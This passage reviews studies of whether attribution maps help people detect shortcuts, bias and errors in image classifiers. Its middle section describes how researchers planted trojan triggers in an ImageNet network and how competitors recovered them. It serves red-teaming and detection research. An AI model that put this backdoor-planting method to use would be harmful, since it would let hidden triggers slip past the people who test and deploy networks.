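Adebayo and colleagues use the word "unknown" for two situations. In the user study, some people had no hint about the signal. The cause-for-concern measure represents someone who looks only at pictures without the signal. Either situation could occur without the other. An engineer who has never heard of hospital tags might see a hundred of them, and an engineer who suspects a tag might have no picture that contains one.

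According to the paper's appendix, a picture that contains the signal exposes the flaw only if the user inspects it, the map explains the score for the class that goes with the signal, and the user notices that the highlight is in the wrong place. A hint helps the user notice this and may lead them to search for suitable pictures. The students who saw wolves in snow had no hint, but their pictures showed the snow, and nearly all the students named it. It is unclear whether the pictures in the dog-breed study contained the planted signal. If they didn't, the hint would have been of little use to participants who had maps.

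When a shortcut comes from the way someone collected the data, its signal probably appears often, so users who miss it probably don't do so for lack of examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test pictures often contain the same spurious signals as the training pictures. These shared signals let a flawed network pass an accuracy test, but they also give the engineer many chances to see the problem on a map.

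Attribution maps can sometimes reveal a shortcut even on pictures that don't contain it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square that researchers had put in the top-left corner of every car picture. On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's highest score still fell on that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain saliency map. A highlighted empty corner looks odd even to someone who doesn't know about the square. The highlight also makes sense, because the network's prediction depends on whether the square is there.

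This example depends on the marker always being in the same place. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* notes that shortcuts often vary in position. When they do, a clean picture has no particular spot for the map to highlight. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to rely on a red patch misclassified a sheep as a cow. The picture had no patch, so Grad-CAM could not show one. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training pictures that had influenced it most and highlighting the influential parts of those pictures.

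### Information that a program can find in a map

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues that maps do contain information about unknown flaws, including maps of clean pictures. They tested this with a classifier rather than with people. They trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes, each from different random weights, and used maps from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The method's score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks.

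The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were ideal and the two kinds of map equally common, its average error, measured in bits, would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(\text{maps of flawed networks},\ \text{maps of normal networks}),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two kinds of map have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, with 50% as the level of guessing. Because they used many networks of each kind, ordinary differences between two training runs can't produce a high score, which solves the problem with the cause-for-concern measure.

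The experiments used three planted signals: a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. They included tests of integrated gradients on clean pictures.

| Clean pictures | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, class that had the signal in training | 83.7% | 90.1% | 85.7% |
| Flat shapes, other classes | 59.0% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| 3D shapes, class that had the signal in training | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
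| 3D shapes, other classes | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

A planted signal therefore left traces even in the maps of clean pictures from unrelated classes. This contradicts the claim that maps contain no information about a flaw unless the picture contains the signal, but people may still be unable to find the flaw. Cardozo and colleagues write that the maps of 3D shapes showed no obvious sign a person could use, although they didn't test this with people.

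For each signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained a new classifier on maps they had already labelled as coming from flawed or normal networks, so the signal was not unknown to the classifier in the way it is to an engineer. An engineer with one suspicious network has no such collection of maps and would need to know the flaw to make one. The classifier's output also doesn't identify the flaw. The classifier may have relied on a side effect of the altered training, such as a change in the texture of the maps, which would show only that something was different.

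Their criticism of the earlier measures is harder to dismiss. They applied the SSIM measures to artificial maps that were either ideal or pure noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, while the noise scored 0.965 and 0.996. Measures that barely separate a perfect map from a random one are of little use. But Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity of almost zero between two random images, so the two teams probably set up SSIM differently. That is another reason not to read much into a value such as 0.39.

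### Fair and biased face recognition

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) trained a fair face-recognition network on a balanced set of artificial faces, and two biased networks on data in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. In an online study, 40 participants each made 32 comparisons between maps from two networks, produced with layer-wise relevance propagation.

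When the biased network's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, people chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. When the training data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence was not reliably related to which network was fair.

Having a second network's maps for comparison wasn't enough to expose the bias, and in one pairing people preferred the wrong network. The evidence that maps misled them is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the binomial test treats each person's choices as independent. Maps of any kind were also poorly suited to showing this flaw, because a gap in the training data, such as a lack of side views for one group, doesn't correspond to any part of a face. People could have found the flaw more easily by comparing the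 networks' error rates on side views of both groups.

### Finding triggers that nobody has described

A rare flaw may be absent from every picture the user has. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied this case by planting 12 trojans in an ImageNet network. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. Some triggers were patches pasted into the picture, such as a smiley face that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Others were styles that covered the whole picture, such as the look of jaguar fur or wood grain. The rest were everyday objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada".

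The researchers pasted patches into only one in every 3,000 training pictures, so someone who looked through 100 random training pictures would have about a 3% chance of seeing a patch. The network's accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an accuracy test would not have given much warning either.

Casper and colleagues first gave attribution methods an unrealistic advantage by applying them to pictures that contained a trigger patch. They checked how closely the maps from 16 methods matched the patch's location in two networks. Only occlusion consistently beat a simple edge detector, though plain gradients, LIME and a few others did modestly better than the detector on average. The test may have favored occlusion, since hiding one area at a time suits a single compact patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with very small or very large features.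 They did not test the maps on people. Even perfect maps would have added little, because anyone who sees the network label a wallet with a green star on it "orangutan" can already guess the trigger.

Casper and colleagues favour an alternative called feature synthesis, which needs no pictures of the trigger. The software starts from a class, such as "cicada", and generates images or patches that push the network towards that answer. A person then looks for what the results have in common. Casper and colleagues tested nine such methods on 1,000 people, with 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. Participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, they were right 49% of the time.

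That is well above chance, but people had eight options to choose from, whereas an engineer would have to come up with the hypothesis alone. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a test without options. The network contained four more trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret, and entrants could use any means to find them. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of them used an improved feature-synthesis method, which also beat the 49% record on the original task.

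The other successful entry, TextCAVs, is a version of TCAV that uses a concept's name instead of collected example pictures. A language model suggested a long list of concepts, and the software ranked them by how much more strongly the network with the trojans responded to each one than an ordinary ImageNet network did. This addressed a weakness that Adebayo and colleagues had found in TCAV, which required people to think of the right concept themselves. But the method had a clean network to compare against, and its users were researchers who knew that a trigger existed and which wrong answer it produced. Planted triggers may also be easier to find than natural flaws, because networks learn them unusually strongly.

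None of the methods in either study reliably helped people find the style triggers. A style, like the blurred background in the X-rays, changes the look of a whole area without adding an object. Casper and colleagues can't tell whether the methods failed to capture the styles or people failed to recognise them in the results.

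## Experiments in which people accept or reject a model's answer

People who see an attribution map are usually deciding whether to accept a model's answer about one picture, and few are looking for a hidden trigger. A sensible-looking map could do harm if they take it as confirmation that the answer is correct.

### From a sensible map to an accepted answer

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a bird "lorikeet", and the map highlights the bird. A viewer might reason as follows:

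1. The map highlights the bird, which is where I would look.
2. The network therefore based its answer on the bird.
3. It must have judged the bird by the features I would use.
4. Its answer is therefore right.

Every step can fail. If the map is wrong, the highlight doesn't show that the network relied on the bird. Clark and colleagues warn that a method biased towards conspicuous structures will often highlight the informative part of a picture by coincidence, and birds tend to stand out from the sky behind them. They mention Atari games, where the important objects contrast sharply with a plain background, and want researchers to re-examine published successes with this in mind. Even a correct map doesn't show which features of the bird the network used, as with the tiger cat. And a network that uses sensible features can still misidentify the bird, as beginners with a field guide often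 do.

The lorikeet comes from Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, and it was really a bee-eater. They observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the network is right or wrong. How much a sensible map should raise a viewer's confidence depends on exactly this:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{sensible map})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{sensible map})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{sensible map}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{sensible map}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

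The last fraction compares how often a sensible map accompanies a right answer with how often it accompanies a wrong one. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1, and the map should not change the viewer's confidence.

### Belief in right and wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In the simplest task, people saw a picture with an explanation of a network's prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The screen did not name the predicted class, so people had to judge by the explanation rather than by their knowledge of birds or household objects.

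The studies covered Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet collects evidence for each class from small patches of the picture and chooses the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps show this same evidence, so by design they accurately reflect how it chose.

| | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, bird species | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
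| BagNet, bird species | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Suppose a network is right 80% of the time, which means odds of 4 to 1. With the figures in the first row, learning that a participant believed one of its predictions multiplies these odds by 72.4/67.2, or about 1.08, and raises the probability that the prediction is right only from 80% to 81%. With the Grad-CAM figures for ImageNet, the probability rises to 84%.

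Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Their figures show that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by looking at the maps, but not that the maps caused the belief, because no group worked without explanations. The researchers reasoned that, with the class names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information. Its members would indeed have had to guess, but if they had still believed 70% of the predictions, a general expectation that computers are usually right would account for the results. Participants also believed more than half of the wrong predictions from two networks that justify their answers by comparing parts of the picture with patches from training pictures, so whatever produced the belief was not specific to heatmaps.

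The rival explanation, that the maps are incorrect, can't account for the BagNet results. People found these maps hard to read. In another task, participants saw BagNet's maps for four candidate bird species and had to say which species the network had chosen. They only needed to find the map with the most red. They were right for 50.4% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly and 30.0% of those it had misclassified, while guessing would give 25%.

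Grad-CAM's maps revealed the network's choice more clearly, but this did not help people correct it. When participants picked the true species from four maps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time if the network was right and 26.4% of the time if it was wrong. Yet they could identify the network's choice on 53.6% of the misclassified pictures. People could learn something from the maps about which species the network favoured, but next to nothing about whether it was right, as the theorem by Chen and colleagues would predict. On ImageNet, people picked the correct class 51.2% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong. They did slightly worse when the screen also showed the true label. Kim and colleagues suggest that a label such as "dog" may lead people to prefer whichever map fits the dog most neatly.

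Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting, such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one, such as driving.

### A comparison with confidence scores alone

Nguyen and colleagues included a group that saw no explanations. They asked 320 online participants whether a network's labels were right, with about half judging ImageNet pictures and half judging dog breeds. Everyone first read a short definition of the label and looked at three sample pictures of that class, then saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence score.

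One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw attribution maps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. Another group saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the network. The last group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the test picture.

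| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM improved judgements on ImageNet by a seventh of a percentage point, and a heatmap with no connection to the network did about as well. The similar training pictures did significantly better than Grad-CAM. In the lorikeet example, they would show a viewer that lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacks.

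Nothing added to the confidence score helped people judge the model's answers on dog breeds. They did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation maps or pictures of similar dogs than with the score alone. With Grad-CAM they did about one point worse, which was not significant. Most participants knew little about dog breeds and may have taken pictures of an almost identical breed as support for the wrong label.

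The scores depend heavily on the mix of pictures. The network was right on only a third of them. It made ordinary errors on another third, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered with tiny changes that made the network fail. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dog breeds.

The results for the adversarial dog images come closest to showing the predicted harm. Every label was wrong, and people who saw similar pictures or a heatmap tended to agree with the labels more often than people who saw only the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the heatmaps often highlighted a broad region of the dog's body without isolating a feature that could identify the breed. Such a heatmap looks sensible for nearly any breed.

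Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and reweighted the results to match how often each kind of picture occurs in practice. On ImageNet, automatically accepting labels above a fixed confidence score led to correct decisions 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were correct 84.79% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were correct up to 88.77% of the time.

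Part of this gain could come from greater willingness to accept. People with explanations generally accepted more labels, and the network was right on about 73% of ImageNet pictures. If a map makes people 5 points more likely to accept every label, right or wrong, their score rises by

$$5 \times (0.73 - 0.27) \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

on the natural mix, and falls by about 1.7 points when only a third of the labels are right. They would seem to have gained insight in one test and lost it in the other, although their ability to tell right from wrong had not changed.

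Greater willingness to accept labels can't explain all of the results, because people with the salient-object detector also did better than the confidence-only group on the natural mix, and they rejected labels more often than others. Their heatmap was made without using the network, so it can't have taught them anything about it. Perhaps it just helped them find the object in a cluttered picture. That would be useful, but Grad-CAM may have helped for the same reason, in which case its gain isn't evidence of insight into the model either.

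Nguyen and colleagues' data also allow a more direct test of whether people accept an answer because the map highlights the object. For ordinary pictures that the network labelled correctly, a participant's accuracy equals their rate of acceptance. The researchers compared this rate with three measures of how well the map matched a box drawn around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on either set. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well the heatmap located the object.

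These correlations are smaller than we would expect if plausible maps were a strong reason to accept an answer. They don't rule the idea out, because most maps may have looked good enough, leaving little variation to detect. People may also judge a map by whether it highlights the animal's face, which overlap with a box doesn't measure. Still, the two best-known studies of accepting and rejecting answers give much stronger support to the claim that maps fail to expose errors than to the claim that sensible-looking maps cause people to miss them.

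Training in machine learning did not obviously make Grad-CAM more useful. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00% accuracy, and the six who used similar training pictures averaged 76.67%. The groups were very small, and no expert worked from confidence scores alone.

### The same prediction with a different highlight

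A cleaner way to test for confirmation is to keep the prediction fixed and change only the explanation. Chen and colleagues did this with invented profiles of people instead of pictures. Each profile gave a person's age and level of education, and participants judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw a model's prediction and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more. There was no real model, so the researchers could combine predictions and explanations freely.

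The researchers assumed that most people consider education more important than age and expect income to rise with both. In a questionnaire, 70 of the 136 participants in the main group expressed these views. The profiles set the two features against each other by describing either a person in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or one in their late forties who had left education after middle school. The 70 participants agreed with the model at the following rates.

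| | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction that fits the person's education | 90.71% | 83.57% |
| Opposite prediction | 22.14% | 25.00% |

Only the comparison within the top row isolates the effect of the explanation on predictions people already found reasonable. In that row, moving the highlight from education to age cut agreement by 7 percentage points (p = 0.017). This is direct evidence that people are more willing to accept an answer when the explanation matches their expectations.

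Moving the highlight to age had a small effect compared with changing the prediction, which lowered agreement by 69 points when the highlight stayed on education. People mostly accepted the answer they would have given anyway, which they could have done without reading the explanation. Moving the highlight to age also made the model seem to rely on the less important feature and implied that youth leads to a high income. We can't tell from the experiment which of these lowered agreement.

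Another 106 participants saw the same kind of profiles with the features renamed "A" and "B". They agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% in the main group. People who can't judge whether an explanation is sensible therefore tend to go along with the model. Part of the gap comes from the design, because half of the predictions in the main group contradicted what most people believe about education and pay. But the result still complicates the idea that people accept answers because they seem plausible.

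The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that anyone made worse decisions. A map of a photograph is also more open to interpretation than a label that lists education as the most important factor. Viewers have to decide what a patch of colour covers, which may make it easier for them to see what they expect.

### How people read the colours

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) studied this decision separately from any judgement about the model. Their 90 participants saw pictures with an outline around the object and Grad-CAM maps that fitted it imperfectly. In each trial, they saw nine versions of the same map, for example with different cut-offs for the weakest highlighting, and selected the versions they thought faithfully captured the object. Their instructions were to check that the highlight covered most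 of the object and stayed mostly within it.

People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the highlighted area was too large and spilled over the object, but only 2.41 when it covered too little of the object. For maps that were too large, they accepted an average of 4.24 versions drawn as contour lines and 3.90 drawn as heatmaps, but only 2.63 drawn as plain masks, which either showed or hid each pixel. For the same map of a polar bear, one person accepted six heatmap versions and another accepted three mask versions. Zhao and colleagues think the person who saw the heatmaps discounted the dimmer areas around the bear.

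This tolerance could hide a shortcut. If a network relies on both an animal and the surrounding snow, the map will cover the animal and some of the snow, and viewers may well count that as a map of the animal. The study didn't test this, because viewers judged only how well the highlight fit the object. It does show that how a designer displays the same scores can change whether they look sensible.

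Readers of highlighted text make a related substitution. Schuff and colleagues showed people randomly coloured reviews and told them that a model was judging whether each review was positive or negative. People rated a word as more important to the model if the word itself expressed strong feeling, whether positive or negative. They were apparently rating what mattered to them rather than to the model. One participant gave a full stop a low rating despite its red highlight, and explained that it was hard to see why a full stop would matter.

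Colour still influenced the ratings far more than anything else. The same team found no effect of a word's sentiment in a later study that used integrated gradients instead of random colours. So people do not simply ignore what a map displays. But when the map shows a model relying on something senseless, which is when a developer most needs to know, some people will underestimate that reliance.

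### Why a focus on the object is weak evidence of a sound model

Developers draw the same inference as viewers, but from a number, the share of a map's score that falls on the object. They take a high share as a sign that the classifier works properly and a low share as a sign that it relies on the background. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 kinds of German traffic sign.

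In half of their datasets, each sign appeared where German traffic rules make it most likely, with warnings about wildlife in the countryside and warnings about children in town. The background gave a clue to which sign it was. In the other half, the researchers chose town or country at random. They trained three types of network on each dataset and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. For signs photographed from the front, the Grad-CAM shares were as follows:

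| Network | Trained with uninformative backgrounds | Trained with informative backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | 91.9% | 90.4% |

By this measure, as expected, the networks trained with informative backgrounds focused less on the sign in seven of the nine comparisons with Grad-CAM and in eight of nine with a version of SHAP. In the top row, however, the network that could have learned from the background appears to focus more on the sign.

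Differences between types of network were much larger. Barely half of the attribution fell on the sign for a ConvNeXt-Small trained with uninformative backgrounds, compared with nine tenths for a ResNet50 trained with informative ones. A developer with a single network and no suitable comparison therefore cannot tell whether its share indicates a problem.

Attention to the background may also be justified. When Sielemann and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Small on triangular signs only, the share of the SHAP scores on the sign rose from 58% to 66%. They presume that a network needs the border between sign and background to distinguish triangles from circles. Networks trained with informative backgrounds were also slightly but consistently more accurate on test pictures with the same kind of backgrounds. Whether reliance on the background is a flaw depends on where people will use the network.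 Wildlife warnings, for example, are nearly always in the countryside, so a rural background can help a car's network recognize them.

None of these networks was badly flawed. The ConvNeXt-Small in the top row, which was trained with informative backgrounds, classified 99.89% of the signs correctly before the researchers mixed up the backgrounds and 99.80% afterward. The check might do better on a network that fails without its usual background, but it would still miss shortcuts within the object. Another difficulty, described in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026), is that a network's internal record of one part of an object can contain information from another part. A highlight on a bird's wing is then uncertain evidence that the wing itself mattered.

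A more direct check is to remove either the object or the shortcut and see whether the network still classifies the picture correctly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes tests of this kind for networks that classify small pictures of clothing. One test picture keeps the garment and replaces everything else with the average colour of the dataset. Another keeps only the shortcut, such as a coloured patch. If the shortcut is a natural background, the researchers fill the space left by the garment with the average colour, so that its outline doesn't reveal the class. They can also test a colour cast over the whole picture, which an attribution map cannot locate. If a network classifies the garment correctly from the tint alone, it must have learned the tint. The method only works for a shortcut that someone already suspects and can isolate.

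### Trust and satisfaction as measures of success

If a sensible-looking explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, they may give the highest trust ratings to the explanations that do most harm. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found signs of this in a study of 136 people who checked an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw highlights other people had made to explain the answers, others saw highlights from integrated gradients or another attribution method, and others saw written explanations or no explanation.

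People found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. Integrated gradients had the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who used them scored highest. Two groups without explanations also did better than people with human highlights or with explanations written by ChatGPT. None of these performance differences between groups was statistically significant, so the ranking may be due to chance. Across individuals, however, lower trust in the AI and lower satisfaction with the explanations were strongly associated with better performance.

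Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge an explanation by a shortcut, checking whether the highlights match their own sense of what is relevant. They warn of "explanation confirmation bias", in which a good explanation of a wrong answer leads people to rely on that answer. The correlation fits this account, but they acknowledge a simpler one. Because the AI was wrong half of the time, people who were suspicious from the start would have scored well whatever the explanation looked like. The same suspicion would have lowered their scores if the AI had been right 95% of the time.

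Researchers still present ratings of this sort as evidence that a method works. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how networks are trained to get cleaner maps. They used adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to cause errors, and added a filter that blurs some of the network's internal feature maps. In a study, 65 participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, and the researchers present this as confirmation that the improvement carries over to human perception.

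That is reasonable as a claim about perception, and Bhusal and colleagues also measured the maps' stability and correctness by other means. But the networks with cleaner maps were less accurate. On a ten-class selection of ImageNet pictures, the ordinary network classified 96.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the network with adversarial training and the filter classified 66.6% correctly. The altered network resisted attacks better, classifying 13.5% of deliberately manipulated pictures correctly, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary one. Still, a user who chose between the two networks by how trustworthy their maps looked could easily pick the one that misclassifies a third of unaltered pictures.

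## How developers and researchers use maps in their work

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the pictures and how many each participant saw, but developers have to decide for themselves which maps to look at and when they have seen enough. To study these decisions, researchers have interviewed developers, watched them work, and checked the conclusions that scientists draw from maps in published papers.

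### Choosing which maps to look at

In *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Sun, Gao and colleagues interviewed five professionals with three to eight years of machine learning experience. All five used attribution maps to check whether a network would cope with unfamiliar pictures. They valued the maps for this but found the work exhausting.

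One developer, who built a detector for fake receipts, wanted to see the map for every picture but usually looked at only some of those the network had got wrong. Another had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and checked only a few major ones. A third felt that showing maps as evidence was often "cherry picking", because nobody could tell whether the examples represented a real pattern or noise. A fourth could not measure how much a flaw seen in a few maps mattered across the whole dataset. According to Sun and colleagues, developers often settled such questions by "gut feeling".

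Interviews with five developers can't show how common these habits are, and the researchers looked for developers who already used maps, so they would not have heard from anyone who had given up on them. But the developers' main complaint, that they can look at only a tiny share of the maps, doesn't depend on who was interviewed, because simple arithmetic shows how serious the problem is.

### How many maps it takes to find a flaw

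Suppose a network has a flaw that is visible on the maps of 2% of pictures. A random map then has a 98% chance of not showing it, and a person who reads 20 random maps misses it completely with probability

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, the person needs $n$ maps, where $0.98^n \le 0.05$. This gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

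or 149 maps. The same calculation for other flaws gives the following numbers.

| Share of maps that show the flaw | Chance that 20 maps all miss it | Maps needed to see it once (95% chance) | Maps needed to see it three times (95% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 | 30 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 124 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 | 313 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 628 |

Common shortcuts are therefore easy to find. If a fifth of horse pictures carry a watermark and the maps highlight it every time, almost anyone who reads 20 maps of horses will see it. Rare flaws are much harder to find, and the table assumes that the reader notices the flaw whenever it appears. A 2% flaw is as hard to find for someone who notices it half the time as a 1% flaw is for someone who always notices it.

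The task becomes impractical when there are many classes. If the flaw affects 2% of the pictures in one class out of 4,000, and the developer doesn't know which class, reading 149 maps per class would mean reading 596,000 in total. At ten seconds a map, that would take about 1,660 hours, or most of a working year.

A developer has to see a flaw more than once to recognise it. A single highlight on a hospital tag could mean that the network relies on tags in general, that this tag happened to matter in this picture, or that the attribution method responds to sharp edges. To tell these apart, the developer needs to see whether the highlight recurs and how often a tag appears without being highlighted. But a developer who looks at 149 maps has only a 57% chance of seeing a flaw that appears in 2% of maps three or more times.

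Those few maps will also be mixed with others that look strange for harmless reasons. If a tenth of the remaining maps contain an odd highlight, the 149 maps will include about three that show the flaw and 15 with harmless oddities. The developer has to remember them all and notice that three have something in common. No single map can reveal this, because each marks places only in its own picture, and the tag may be in a different corner each time. People who read maps one by one, as many of Im and colleagues' participants did, never compare them. Some tools sort or group maps automatically, including *Shared Interest* (2022) and one that Sun and colleagues built after their interviews.

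Developers can improve their chances of finding a flaw by starting with maps of the network's mistakes. If a flaw shows up on 2% of all maps but causes a quarter of the errors, there is only about a 0.3% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen error maps will show it. This doesn't work for a shortcut that produces right answers, because the evidence is in the maps of correct predictions, which developers are least likely to check.

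### How developers search for flaws, and when they stop

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 practitioners examine a network that identified ten species of bird and had planted flaws. All the practitioners had experience with machine learning, but six had built at most one vision model, and seven had been building them for at least four years. In the training data, cacti appeared in every picture of a Gila woodpecker and in no other picture. The pine grosbeaks were all red males, although the females are yellow. The network also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, and its answers were correct because the test pictures showed water too.

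Each participant had about an hour. Besides SmoothGrad attribution maps, the software showed them text labels for the highlighted parts, a summary of which features recurred across pictures, and notes on what distinguishes the species.

Participants typically began with a table of the species that the network confused. When they selected a pair, they saw four columns of pictures and maps, two with correct answers and two with mistakes, one for each direction of the confusion. They compared the columns, guessed which feature caused the confusion, and checked the guess against more maps or the summary. Some instead started with a surprising feature in the summary, such as water, and then looked for it on individual maps.

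About two thirds of the participants found flaws. The average was 3.5 flaws with a suitable correction, although the published charts omit three experienced participants who found fewer than two. Observing participants this way shows how people search and when they stop, but not how often they would have succeeded without maps, because everyone had them. Someone comparing pictures of woodpeckers might have noticed the cacti anyway. The text labels and summaries may also account for much of this success. Participants who knew little about birds found it hard to tell from a map which meaningful feature the network had used, so they read the labels. This fits the idea that maps locate the evidence without identifying it.

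One planted problem shows how hard it is to interpret a single case. The network had mistaken one lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both very experienced, could suggest a plausible cause. The others pointed out that they had no other examples of the mistake to compare it with.

Other participants had plenty of examples but stopped investigating early. Some formed a wrong theory from very few pictures, didn't check it, and proposed corrections for a problem that the network didn't have. One decided that the network relied too heavily on colour for most species. Pictures of several species seemed to confirm this, so the participant didn't work out which colours and species were affected or look for other flaws. Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Here the maps seemed to confirm a theory about a flaw in the network rather than a belief that the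 network was sound.

Some participants also believed that the features highlighted in correct predictions must be the relevant ones, so they dismissed the features highlighted in wrong predictions. Suppose the network recognises a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it is sitting on. In another picture without a cactus, the network relies on the bird's plumage and gets the species wrong. Someone with this belief would wrongly conclude that the cactus is good evidence and the plumage is bad evidence. Participants thought further about the possible flaws after a warning, so the mistake may be easy to prevent.

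Only two of the 18 participants asked how the software had computed the maps, and none considered that some highlighted pixels might be noise. If the maps had been wrong, which is the rival explanation, the participants would probably not have noticed.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners how they would decide whether a network that recognises rooms for blind people was ready for use. Attribution maps were almost the only explanation method the practitioners mentioned. Most changed the data or the model and watched whether the results improved, without testing their theories about what the network had learned. Only three described a direct test, such as masking everything that wasn't white in a picture of a kitchen to see whether the network became more confident.

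No participant could give a precise rule for when to stop. One no longer looked at maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy, and so would miss shortcuts like the water around the mergansers. Three quarters of those with moderate or high experience talked about searching for hidden flaws only after the interviewers raised the subject. Most also used maps to communicate with colleagues or clients, which gives them a reason to choose maps that look convincing.

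People described what they would do, and they may be more careful with a real product. Balayn and colleagues had also held 18 interviews about a room classifier to prepare for the bird study, so the two papers may report on some of the same people.

### Data scientists who trusted their charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found similar habits among data scientists working with tabular data instead of pictures. They observed 11 people at a large technology company. The participants examined a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using either SHAP charts or a generalised additive model. Such a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show exactly how it works.

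The researchers had planted several problems, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. When they asked about the relationship between age and income, only four of the 11 participants expressed any suspicion. One participant, who was using the exact charts, said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, even though any mention of confusion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

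These participants already had a question that directed them to the right feature, and some had explanations that were certain to be correct, so their failures are hard to blame on incorrect explanations, or entirely on not knowing where to look. They were more cautious when given separate explanations for 20 individual wrong predictions and asked how to improve the model. Eight of the 11 recognised that they couldn't do this effectively.

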